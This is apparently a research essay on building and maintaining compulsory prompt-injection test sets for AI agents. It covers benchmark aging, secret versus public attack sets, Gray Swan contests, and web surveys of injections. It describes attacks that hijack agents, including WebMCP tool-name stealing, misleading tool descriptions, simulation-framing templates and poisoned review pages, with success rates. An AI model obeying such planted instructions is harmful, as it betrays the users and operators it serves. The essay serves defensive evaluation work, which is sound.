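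*Gate AI* (2026) describes further checks for detectors. One is to score the detector twice, first on a random split of the data and then on a split that keeps near-duplicates together, so that a rewording of a training prompt can't appear in the test data. The difference between the scores estimates how much near-duplicates inflated the first score. Another check is to reword a prompt and see whether the detector classifies it differently.

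A lower score on new attacks doesn't by itself prove memorization, because the new attacks may be harder, as they probably were for ImageNet. The tester should compare gains instead. Suppose an agent improves from 70% to 95% on the public set after training. If it also improves from 60% to 84% on new attacks, it has learned nearly as much as its public gain suggests, even though it still scores lower on the new ones. If it improves only from 60% to 62%, almost all of its gain is limited to the public set. With 200 new attacks, each score is uncertain by 5 to 7 points, which is precise enough to tell those two agents apart.

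## How quickly does an attack set go out of date?

An attack set would become less useful over time even if no developer trained a product on it. Models may come to resist its attacks, attackers may turn to other methods, and products may gain features that the set doesn't test. A set can be out of date in one of these ways but not another, so each needs its own measure.

| Kind of aging | Measure | Example from the library page |
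|---|---|---|
| Saturation | How often each item succeeds against current models without added defenses | No current model renews the loans |
| Drift | Share of recently reported attacks whose trick and goal match an item | Attackers now target the branch addresses instead of the comments |
| Gaps | Share of a product's inputs, tools and permissions that at least one item tests | The library adds a tool for paying fines, and no item uses it |

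A low success rate shows that an attack set is saturated only if the agent read the attacks and could have carried them out. *GRAD* (2026) includes both checks in a test of an undefended agent running on DeepSeek Flash. One of 70 attacks succeeded. The planted text reached the agent every time, and the agent completed 34 of 35 harmless tasks, so the model was resisting the attacks.

Drift is harder to measure because doing so requires dated reports of real attacks. Most collections of jailbreaks have no dates, according to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), which reconstructed some dates from archived copies of a website that listed new jailbreaks.

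### AgentDojo since 2024

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), released that June with 629 attack cases, is old enough to show all three kinds of aging. Its main built-in attack, a note that claims to come from the user and asks the agent to do the attacker's task first, succeeded 47.7% of the time against GPT-4o. An older attack that tells the model to disregard its instructions, which had been public since 2022, succeeded 5.4% of the time.

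| Results published | Model without added defenses | Success of built-in attacks |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | GPT-4o | 47.7% |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.9% |
| January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 11% |
| 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% |
| 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% |

The tests used different selections of cases, so only large differences in their results are meaningful. The built-in attacks became much less effective against Anthropic's models within months, but a Google model from 2025 failed about as often as GPT-4o had, so a custodian who tested only Claude would have retired the attacks too early.

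The January 2025 figure comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI staff and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for the same model, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. They developed the attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others, where the best attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and chat environments.

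CAISI also found that AgentDojo had no cases in which an attacker got the agent to run a program from an untrusted address, send away all of the user's cloud files, or email a personalized phishing message to everyone the user was meeting that day. CAISI added all three and often succeeded with each.

No laboratory seems to have announced that the built-in attacks had stopped being informative. CAISI's post is an early sign that they had, since it concluded that evaluations have to adapt to each new system. Researchers who design defenses kept using the attacks, though there was less and less to measure. Ma and colleagues, whose AutoDojo tests supplied the two 2026 figures in the table, point out that every defense added to Claude Haiku 4.5 gets a near-perfect score, because the model almost never fails even without one.

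If an attack already fails every time, adding a defense can't improve the security score, but it can lower the score for harmless tasks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls against a list of permitted actions. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, even without the gateway, the built-in attack failed in all 20 attempts on each of two 2026 models. The gateway's only effect on the scores was to cut the harmless tasks completed from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee. But it also stopped seven actions that the attacker wanted, including payments and password changes, so the models were less resistant than the zero success rates suggested. Zero successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%.

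The stock attacks went out of date faster than the environment around them. Debenedetti and colleagues had expected this and designed AgentDojo so that others could add attacks and tasks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, June 2026) reported that automatically generated injections for AgentDojo's tasks still succeeded against GPT-5 about 5% of the time. New tasks also help reveal weaknesses. MetaSecAlign, the model trained to resist injections, failed on 1.9% of attacks in AgentDojo but more than four times as often on the newer tasks in *AgentDyn* (2026).

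### How long individual attacks last

The best records of individual attacks cover jailbreaks, and most date from 2023 and 2024. *Do Anything Now* (2023) tested three versions of GPT-3.5 with prompts that people had shared online. Prompts from the largest communities worked about equally well on the March and June versions. On the November version, 71% of these prompts, including those that had worked best before, succeeded less than 10% of the time.

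The November version also refused harmless questions, such as a simple sum, when they appeared inside one of the prompts that no longer worked. It had apparently learned to recognize the prompts themselves. Three prompts from smaller communities still succeeded more than 80% of the time, perhaps because fewer people had seen them.

Something similar may have happened in a much newer test. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran known kinds of jailbreak on eight models with downloadable weights. The jailbreaks still worked on average, raising the rate of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%. But three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the same requests asked plainly. One explanation the team offers is that these models refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. If so, testing with a well-known attack can make a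 model seem safer than it is with ordinary requests.

Methods for generating attacks last longer than the text of individual attacks. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) retested a range of jailbreaks every two weeks. On GPT-3.5, handwritten prompts and most disguised wordings stopped working, while several programs that generate prompts continued to work fairly well. GPT-4's results changed less. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) also found that handwritten prompts became less effective as GPT-3.5 was updated, whereas its own program, which wrote new prompts for each version, kept a success rate above 80%. A custodian could therefore keep an item useful for longer by storing the attack method and having a program write new wording for each release.

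Newer models generally resist old attacks better. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found lower success rates on the newer ones, most clearly within a single family. Alice, an AI security vendor, tested business scenarios in May 2026 and later reran them on newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 failed at least once in 58% of the scenarios, compared with 17% for Opus 4.8. However, Alice called the results across all companies mixed.

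There is little evidence on whether attacks start working again after an update. *JailbreakRadar* recorded small rises and falls in attack success rates after one update of GPT-3.5, but no clear return of old attacks. No published study seems to have tracked a fixed set of prompt injections against live agents month by month, so their typical lifetime is unknown.

A set built from attacks that beat the strongest models will probably stay useful for longer, because the cheaper models in many small products have further to catch up. Gray Swan reran 2,679 successful attacks on 13 models. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, while attacks that had beaten weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones.

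### Tools that change during a session

Some attacks are missing from a set because the feature they exploit is too new. WebMCP lets a page add, remove and replace tools while an agent is using it. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, examined what a hostile script could do with that ability. The script might come from an advertising company whose code the site loads into its pages.

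The team gave agents four jobs: searching a knowledge base, emailing a sales report, completing a purchase and updating a graphics driver. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the hostile tool and sent it data from the task.

| What the hostile script does | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a genuine tool and registers its own under the same name | 100% | 100% | 82% |
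| Registers its own tool under that name first | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Describes its tool as a required step in the job | 78% | 38% | 62% |
| Puts a similar claim near the start of a 1,203-word description | 35% | 0% | 72% |

An agent could resist all of AgentDojo's built-in attacks and still fail against one that changes its list of tools, because the built-in attacks only plant text in the data that tools return. Adding more planted comments and emails would not test for this.

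Better models don't fix this either. Both name-stealing attacks also succeeded every time against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent calls the tool by the right name and has no obvious way to detect that the tool behind it has changed. Attacks that use misleading descriptions depend more on the model's judgment, and their average success rate fell from 74% on the two older models to 59% on the three newer ones. That progress was uneven. A hostile tool with a plausible business name succeeded 30% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, although chance could explain that difference if each figure rests on about 40 runs.

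The attack's success also depended on when the page changed. The misleading description worked 82% of the time when it appeared before the agent had handled anything sensitive, and 28% of the time when it appeared just before the agent's final action. A test item for this attack therefore has to specify when the page changes and what it changes to.

Lee and colleagues stopped all the name-stealing attacks by tying each tool's name to the source that registered it, and they prevented the other leaks by limiting what data an outside company's tool could receive. They simulated these checks outside the browser and used a substitute for Chrome's version of WebMCP, so results in real browsers may differ. In particular, a script loaded from another company normally runs with the page's own identity, so a browser would have to track where each script came from. If browsers manage this, the name-stealing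 items could become ordinary browser tests with one correct result.

The user may notice some of these attacks because the agent often fails to finish its job. Agents finished only 17% or 18% of their jobs after a script had taken over a tool's name, compared with more than 80% after a misleading description. Lee and colleagues think an attacker could raise the lower completion rate by having the hostile tool return a convincing reply.

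### Malware detectors and the order of time

Malware researchers have studied drift for longer, and some of their early tests missed it by mixing apps from different years. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) re-examined two well-known Android malware detectors using about 130,000 apps from 2014 to 2016. When they split the apps into training and test sets at random, regardless of year, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, as in real use, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

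The random mixture had let the detectors train on samples newer than some of those they were tested on. A family of malware that first appeared in 2016 could have one variant in the training data and another in the test. Testers can easily make the same error with prompt injections, because a new trick may appear in hundreds of rewordings within weeks. They can avoid it by recording when each attack first appeared and scoring a product separately on attacks that appeared after its training ended.

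Newer detectors show the same decline. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) trained four detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014. The best one missed 1.7% of malware from the same period, 51% of malware from 2016 and 2017, and 64% of malware from 2018 to 2025. Its false alarms became slightly rarer, so a company that tracked only complaints about blocked apps would not have noticed the decline. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, May 2026) reported F1 scores of about 90 out of 100 on apps from the training period, about 40 on later apps and about 30 on the latest. Those scores were based only on an app's code and declared permissions. Adding data on the app's behavior and structure raised the best score on the latest apps to 48. Both teams found large differences between years, so drift doesn't follow a smooth curve.

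Retraining helps, but *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the original study, warns that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently. *Moirae* (2026) instead has AI agents judge each app without training on old samples. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while one conventional detector's fell from 92% to 62%. However, its language models were probably trained on text written after 2021, so they may have had some of the knowledge of the future that Pendlebury and colleagues warned about.

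### Keeping 1,000 items useful

Suppose that 5% of the useful items in a set stop being useful each month. A set that starts with 1,000 useful items would have about 540 left after a year (1,000 × 0.95^12). To keep the number at 1,000, the custodian would have to add 50 a month.

| Monthly loss | Useful items after 6 months | After 12 months | New items needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 833 | 694 | 360 |
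| 5% | 735 | 540 | 600 |
| 10% | 531 | 282 | 1,200 |
| 20% | 262 | 69 | 2,400 |

The rate at which prompt injections go out of date is unknown. In the tests by Haque and colleagues, the share of malware that the best detector caught halved in roughly two years, a loss of about 3% a month. The GPT-3.5 jailbreaks stopped working much faster. If nearly all of them worked in June 2023 and 71% had failed by November, the average loss was over 20% a month, though it may all have come with a single update. Because losses can come suddenly, a custodian should recheck the set after every major model release as well as at fixed intervals.

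Standards groups work more slowly. The WebMCP group left the proposed attack set undecided from early March to 20 August 2026. At 5% a month, a set of 1,000 would have lost about 250 items by then. Even the WildList's delay was shorter, at about 40 days, and China's rules recommend monthly updates. The group could approve the parts that rarely change, such as the format of an item, the pass rule and the procedure for adding attacks, and let a custodian issue new items without another vote.

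### Versions, retirement and cost

An attack set needs version numbers, as Test262 does. Debenedetti and colleagues planned to issue a minor release of AgentDojo when they added more tasks of a familiar kind, and a major release when they added very different or much harder ones. Corrections, such as the fixes CAISI's staff made to several faulty scenarios, also need a new version number because they can change an agent's score.

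When a major version appears, the custodian could run several unchanged agents on both the old set and the new one. If they all score 8 points lower on the new set, the test has become harder. Each version should also come with a list of what it leaves out. Maple and colleagues provide one for their jailbreak benchmark, which doesn't cover agents with tools, conversations of several turns or attacks hidden in images. A buyer can see from that list that a good score is no evidence of how well a browsing agent resists attacks.

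The custodian should retire an attack only if it fails against a varied group of current models without added defenses, including small and cheap ones, and nobody has recently reported a similar attack. Sixty attempts with no successes would show with 95% confidence that the attack's average success rate across the group is below about 5%. The custodian could then move the attack to a reserve list and rerun it after each model release. This would catch any attack that started working again, without letting hundreds of attacks that are easy to resist raise everyone's score.

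Running the tests is fairly cheap. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that running all 629 AgentDojo attack cases with GPT-4o cost about $35, or less than 6 cents each. At that price, 60 attempts on each of 1,000 items would cost about $3,300. Staff time costs far more. CAISI's staff spent several days improving and extending AgentDojo. If writing and checking one new attack takes half a day, 600 new attacks a year would take 300 working days, more than one full-time job.

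The AgentDojo paper promises to fix errors and update the tasks, but no institution had funded the benchmark specifically. That arrangement may be enough for a research tool, but a compulsory set would need steadier funding, because companies could lose their conforming status over a faulty item that nobody had been paid to check. Implementers could pay fees, as antivirus companies do for VB100, with lower rates for small developers. Alternatively, a public body such as CAISI could maintain the set. The companies under test would then not be paying the tester, but the work would depend on government budgets.

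## Should the attacks be published or held back?

A custodian that commissions new attacks also has to decide who may read them. Implementers can see published attacks, while the tester keeps held-out attacks secret.

Publication makes a test easier to correct. OpenAI could read the problems and checks in SWE-bench Verified, so it could show that many of the problems rejected correct solutions. The library item might have a similar fault if, for example, the user's request could reasonably include renewing the loans. If the item were public, the maker of an agent that failed it could point this out, and anyone could rerun it to check. The developer of a free browser extension could also run the whole set without paying a fee or asking permission. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), by researchers from Microsoft and elsewhere, published the attacks from a public prompt injection challenge for anyone to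 download.

Holding attacks back makes it harder for developers to fit their products to the test and for attackers to copy them. But if a tester reports that an agent failed 4% of secret attacks, everyone else has to trust the tester that the attacks were fair and that no competitor had seen them.

### AILuminate's practice and official prompts

MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs benchmarks for the AI industry, uses both published and secret prompts in AILuminate, which tests whether chatbots give unsafe answers on 12 subjects such as violent crime and privacy. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 English prompts at random from a single pool (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). Developers practice on one set, and MLCommons uses the other for official grades.

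| Version | Prompts | Who judges the answers | May the results be published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, free to everyone | Open-source model, on the user's own computer | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 practice prompts | Open-source model, on the developer's own computer | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 practice prompts | MLCommons' private evaluator | No |
| Official | 12,000 secret prompts | MLCommons' private evaluator | Yes |

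The same page describes the demo prompts as a sample of the official test, which would mean that a tenth of the secret prompts were public. Ghosh and colleagues say the demo prompts come from the practice set, which makes more sense. Developers have to request the full practice set, although MLCommons often calls it public.

After an official test, a developer receives a grade report but no list of the prompts the system failed, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* This protects the prompts but prevents the developer from finding grading mistakes. The evaluator flags many safe answers as unsafe because MLCommons tuned it to miss as few unsafe ones as possible. Outsiders can't easily challenge a grade either, because MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid publishing results from the demo or practice versions. A researcher who found that a highly graded chatbot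 did badly on the practice prompts could not publish that as an AILuminate result.

MLCommons keeps the evaluator secret because a developer could otherwise install it as a filter, block every answer it would fail, and earn a perfect grade for a system that isn't perfectly safe. Secrecy matters less in a test of agents. If the test checks whether the agent renewed the loans, a product that blocks every renewal the user didn't request has solved the actual problem. The tester would need to hide only details that reveal that it's a test, such as the account number that the pretend attacker always uses.

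AILuminate also prohibits companies from tuning a system to refuse all questions about the tested subjects. The system a company advertises must have the same model, system prompt and safety features as the one MLCommons tested. Companies that break these rules can be permanently banned.

### What the jailbreak test withholds

By October 2026, AILuminate's safety test had reached version 1.4, and MLCommons had released version 1.0 of its separate jailbreak test. According to MLCommons, version 0.5 of the jailbreak test took its baseline from the 1,200 public demo prompts. For version 1.0, Maple and colleagues chose 264 harmful requests and 12 kinds of attack, and scored 11 of those kinds.

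The team published its classification of attacks, the scoring rubric, the evaluator's error rates and an overall grade for each of the eight models. It withheld the attack prompts, the code and even the names of the attacks it used. Authorized auditors can examine the full evidence, and one member organization has already reviewed how the team implemented the attacks. Anyone who reviews a compulsory set of attacks shouldn't also be preparing a product for the test.

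Maple and colleagues treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm that could realistically follow. They also withheld each model's results by subject because they couldn't yet give proper margins of error. They plan to publish those results once they can.

The attacks came from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a determined attacker could find most of the methods elsewhere. Keeping this set secret probably does more to stop developers from tuning their chatbots to pass the test than to protect those chatbots from attackers.

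### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan's sets contain attacks that people wrote to beat particular agents. The company held its first large agent contest in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the follow-up contest held in late 2025.

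| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attacks kept for the benchmark | 4,700 | 2,679 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the first contest, people could attack an agent by chatting with it or by planting text in data it read. Planted text succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct chat in 5.7%. Gray Swan then ran the 4,700 best attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten, most models failed in nearly all of them. As in the later contest, attacks that beat strong models usually worked on weaker ones too. Models from the same company also tended to share weaknesses.

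The paper's abstract mentions releasing this benchmark, but the main text describes a private leaderboard that future contests would update. The stated reasons for keeping it private were to prevent misuse and overfitting to known attacks.

The second contest had a stricter standard for a successful attack. In nearly every scenario, the agent's final reply also had to hide the attack from the user. Gray Swan shares different parts of the results with different groups. Anyone can download the test environments, but the only public attacks are 95 that beat the Chinese model Qwen and no closed model. Researchers can ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark for them. Each participating AI company receives the attacks on its own models and on models with downloadable weights, and the British and American government institutes receive everything. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from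 a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own security tests.

This division has two drawbacks. The 95 public attacks don't endanger customers of closed models, but they do endanger people who run Qwen, and nobody can update every downloaded copy of a model. The participating companies also hold many of the benchmark's attacks. Anthropic, for instance, can study the ones that beat Claude, so a later Claude's score on the same 2,679 attacks would mix attacks Anthropic had seen with ones it hadn't. A small developer outside the partnership gets the environments but has to write most of the attacks itself.

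Gray Swan updates the set by repeating the contest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported a larger round in October, with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios every week until 2 November. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies, in which vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements.

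### What attackers gain from a published attack

Some attacks that succeeded in the contests could be reused widely. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks that told the agent it was inside a simulation. With only small changes, this template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five most reusable templates came from one person each, so publishing them would give many people an ability that few have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore described the templates only in general terms.

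An attack is much less dangerous to publish if it is old and every current model resists it, or if it has already circulated for a year. Maple and colleagues suggest asking whether a release merely documents a weakness or makes it substantially easier to exploit. A custodian could apply that test to each attack. The custodian could add a rephrased version of the well-known "ignore your instructions" trick to the public set at once, but should wait to add a new template that works on nine models.

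### Why a secret set wears out

A held-out set loses value even if no developer sees an item, because developers learn something about the set from every reported score. Suppose a set has n items and a developer submits k versions of a product. If the developer fixes all the versions in advance, the largest difference between a version's score and its true ability grows roughly like √((log k)/n). If the developer designs each version after seeing the earlier scores, the error can grow like √(k/n). With 1,000 items and 100 versions, ignoring constants, the first formula gives about 7 percentage points and the second about 32.

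An extreme example shows where the difference comes from. Imagine 100 detectors that label texts as attacks or harmless by fixed but random rules, so each is right half the time in the long run. On a secret set of 1,000 texts, the best of them will score about 54% by luck. A developer who knows all 100 scores can do better by reversing every detector that scored below 50% and taking a majority vote on each text. The detectors now average about 51.3% on this set, and the majority is right about 60% of the time. On new texts, the majority is still right only half the time. A developer who keeps each change that raised the score and drops each change that lowered it is exploiting the same luck more slowly.

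Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy, the reusable holdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The tester has a public set of attacks and a secret set of the same kind, and chooses a threshold, such as 5 points. For each new version, the tester calculates both scores and compares them with a little random noise added. If they differ by less than the threshold, the tester reports the public score, which the developer could have calculated anyway. If they differ by more, the tester reports the secret score with some noise added. After a fixed number of these secret-score reports, the tester stops answering.

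If a version scores 95% on the public set and 93% on the secret one, the developer is told "95%" and learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If the secret score is 74%, the developer is told a figure close to 74% and learns that the public gains weren't real. The noise keeps any single secret item from affecting the answers much. The original bound on that influence is 2B/(σn), where B is the budget, σ is the amount of noise and n is the number of secret items. A tester who wants to double the budget without leaking more therefore needs twice as many items or twice as much noise.

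The method has limits besides the budget. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of misleading ideas it can handle grows only with the square of the secret set's size. The guarantees can also be loose. Under the formula in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019), the error allowed at 95% confidence is at least 4.5 times the threshold, so even a 2-point threshold guarantees accuracy only to within about 9 points. A company whose agent just missed the pass mark would reasonably object to losing its certificate because of random noise.

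*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler method for competitions. The tester remembers a participant's best score so far and sets a minimum step, such as 2 points. If a new version beats the best score by more than the step, the tester reports its score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the tester repeats the old best. For example, if a participant's best score is 80% and a new version scores 81%, the tester reports 80% again, so the participant can't tell whether the change helped. If the new version scores 84.3%, the tester reports 84%. This hides the small lucky gains that the voting trick depends on. Blum and Hardt also tested the method on real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions.

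A participant with several accounts can weaken it. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts and to the inverse cube of the permitted error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 1,000 items keep the error to about 10 points for a participant with one account and about 22 points for a participant with ten. Reducing the error to 10 points for the participant with ten accounts would take 10,000 items.

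A worse problem with using the Ladder for certification is that it reports only improvements, so an agent that became less secure after a model update would keep its old score. It suits a leaderboard for developers still working on a defense, but a certificate needs a fresh measurement.

The easiest protection is to give companies few results and little detail. If a company may take four official tests a year and is told only "pass" or "fail", at most 16 sequences of results are possible. By the same rough measure as before, that limits the error to √(log 16/1,000), or about 5 points. But the company learns almost nothing about what to fix, so it also needs a practice set.

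### Leaks through the test itself

None of these methods helps if the developer can read the attacks. To test a model that runs on a company's servers, the tester has to send the attacks there, and the company may log them. MLCommons warns that recorded prompts can easily end up in later training data by accident. Its official test requires the system to be reachable through a hosting service or an online interface, so all 12,000 secret prompts pass through another company's computers and stay secret only if that company follows the rules.

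A tester can limit how many of the attacks a company receives by drawing a new random sample from the set for each test. If each test uses 200 of 1,000 attacks, a company that has taken four tests will still not have received about 41% of them. However, the scores are less precise, because chance variation is more than twice as large with 200 attacks as with 1,000.

On-site testing keeps the attacks out of the logs. The tester brings the attacks to a computer with no outside connection, runs the agent against simulated websites and erases everything afterward. This works well for an open-source agent with a downloadable model. It is harder for a large company, which would have to reproduce its server-side filters on the isolated machine. A small developer who rents a model from such a company can't arrange the test alone.

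Marker strings help to detect accidental training on the attacks. The custodian puts a unique random string in every file of the set, and companies remove files with that string from their training data. If a model can later complete the string from its first half, it was probably trained on the files. But the string mustn't appear on the page the agent visits, because an agent could learn to recognize it as the sign of a test. Server logs therefore wouldn't contain it. To trace leaked logs, the tester could give each company's test pages slightly different invented details, such as the name of a library branch. If a later model can supply the name used for one company, this suggests that company's logs leaked, though they may have leaked even if it can't.

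To address distrust of the tester, the custodian can combine each secret item with a random number and publish a cryptographic hash of the result before the first test. The random number prevents outsiders from confirming a guess at the item's text. If a company later disputes an item, the custodian reveals that item and its number, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the item hasn't changed since the test began. The other items stay secret. The hash doesn't show that the item was fair or that nobody leaked it.

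### Mixed designs

| Design | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public examples with secret siblings | Developers can practice and find faults | Training on the public tricks also raises the secret score |
| Release after a repair period | Outsiders can eventually check every item | Products that nobody updates remain exposed |
| Rotation | A leak spoils only one round | Somebody has to keep paying for new attacks |

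AILuminate follows the first design and prepares for the third by keeping reserve prompts that MLCommons can move into the official set. A custodian could also produce siblings by recombining the building blocks of jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, tests models with 1,000 random combinations of these blocks and 500 that experts composed. A custodian with 100 blocks could make 161,700 combinations of three, so a developer could know every block without knowing which attacks the next test would use. However, some combinations would make no sense, and developers could still fit their defenses to the blocks.

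A repair period would work like the deadlines used for software flaws. The custodian would send a new attack privately to the companies whose agents failed to resist it, then publish it after perhaps 90 days. There may be no safe date to publish a template that still works against widely used downloadable models.

Using a contest to supply the attacks can keep the cost of rotation down. Gray Swan's second contest paid less than $5 in prizes per successful attack, or about $15 for each one it kept, not counting staff and computing. The price may be rising. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models because the work has become more technical.

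The three designs can be combined, with each attack passing through them in turn. A new attack would start out secret and would not count toward any certificate until the custodian had checked it. It would then appear in a few rounds of official tests, go privately to the companies that failed it, and finally join the public set, which every implementer would have to resist. Small developers would get the full text of every attack the floor requires agents to resist, but later than attackers who had found it themselves.

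### Reading the gap between public and secret scores

MLCommons balanced its public and secret sets so that a system should score about the same on both, and it asks developers to get in touch if their grades differ significantly. With 1,000 items in each set, chance could explain why an agent resists 95% of public attacks and 93% of secret ones, but it couldn't plausibly explain a secret score of 80%. With a gap that large, the agent has probably become fitted to the public items, provided that agents finished before the public set came out score about the same on both.

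Equal scores are harder to interpret, because the two sets may share tricks that the agent has learned, as BIPIA's sets did for PIGuard, or the secret set may have leaked. Attacks from a new round can reveal either problem. Suppose an agent resists 94% of the old secret attacks but only 85% of 200 new ones. If older agents resist both groups at the same rate, the old set no longer reliably measures this product's resistance, and the custodian should publish it and move on to the next set.

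## Is a limited minimum better than none?

However a custodian mixes public and secret attacks, a fixed set can only contain attacks that somebody has already written. The argument for making one compulsory anyway has four steps:

1. Many of the attacks that agents meet on the web are crude or copied.
2. Some products fail even these.
3. A shared test would show which products fail.
4. A requirement would make their developers repair them.

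There is fairly good evidence that crude attacks are common and that some products fail to resist them, but much less evidence on whether a requirement would get those products fixed.

### What surveys of the web have found

A small share of public web pages already contain instructions aimed at AI systems, known as prompt injections. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. It added matches from two services that scan internet-connected machines, then removed tutorials and articles about the subject. It found 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. In the Common Crawl sample, only 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) had any, or about one in 87,000.

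Just over half of the 15,387 validated prompt injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends along with a page. People don't normally see headers, and headers can influence a model only if the agent's software passes them on. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* points out that the team checked this largest group the least, accepting every header match as genuine without individual review.

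There is no doubt about the copying. Just 54 templates account for 95% of the injections, and the commonest, which asks for random numbers, appears 3,504 times. About 99% simply tell the model to drop its task and do something else. Their purposes are less alarming than the total suggests. (The counts overlap because one injection can have several purposes.)

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
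| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce garbage | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

A set that sampled these texts in proportion to how often they appear would consist largely of pranks and notices to bots. Some of those notices aren't attacks, since a site owner may reasonably ask an AI system not to copy biographies. A custodian should therefore choose items by potential harm as well as frequency.

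Google searched Common Crawl too and found mostly pranks, search promotion and experiments by individual site owners, with few of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) examined the headers of 217 million responses from a later crawl and found injection attempts from only 30 sites, 22 of which were playing pranks.

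However, all these searches relied on known phrases or keywords, so they were bound to find familiar attacks. An archive also misses most pages behind a login, and a hostile site can show an injection to AI agents and a clean page to everyone else. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the server classified the visitor as an AI bot, so some servers already make that distinction.

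Some attempts are more serious. The security company Forcepoint documented ten live injections, one of which contained complete instructions for a PayPal payment, though trackr.live notes that nobody has shown that an agent obeyed. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. By August, criminals were developing tools for indirect injection, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). Crude and copied attacks make up most of what surveys can detect, but they may not make up most of the attacks that cost people money.

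Planted text also lasts. Khodayari and colleagues loofor archived copies of the affected pages from a year earlier, and 65.8% of the copies they found already contained an injection. An attack that no longer fools the best models may still be on a page that a weaker model reads.

### Products that fail simple attacks

Models rarely obeyed these real injections. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them by having 13 models summarize the pages, which were supplied in four formats. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs on plain text and 0.2% on raw server responses. The second figure makes the models look safer than they are, because about a quarter of the raw responses made the model fail altogether, mostly by being too long. Small models followed injections most often, in 8.0% of runs on plain text. The test covered only summaries, so it doesn't show how often an agent with tools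 would act on an injection.

*Voluntary Servitude* (2026) describes an experiment in which four live browser agents read a poisoned review page and recommended a listing. Each agent had 20 trials with a plain injected instruction and 20 with a different attack. The table shows how often each agent chose the attacker's listing.

| Browser agent | Plain injection | Different attack |
|---|---|---|
| Brave's assistant | 100% | 100% |
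| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | 20% | 100% |
| Perplexity's Comet | 0% | 60% |
| OpenAI's Codex browser | 0% | 20% |

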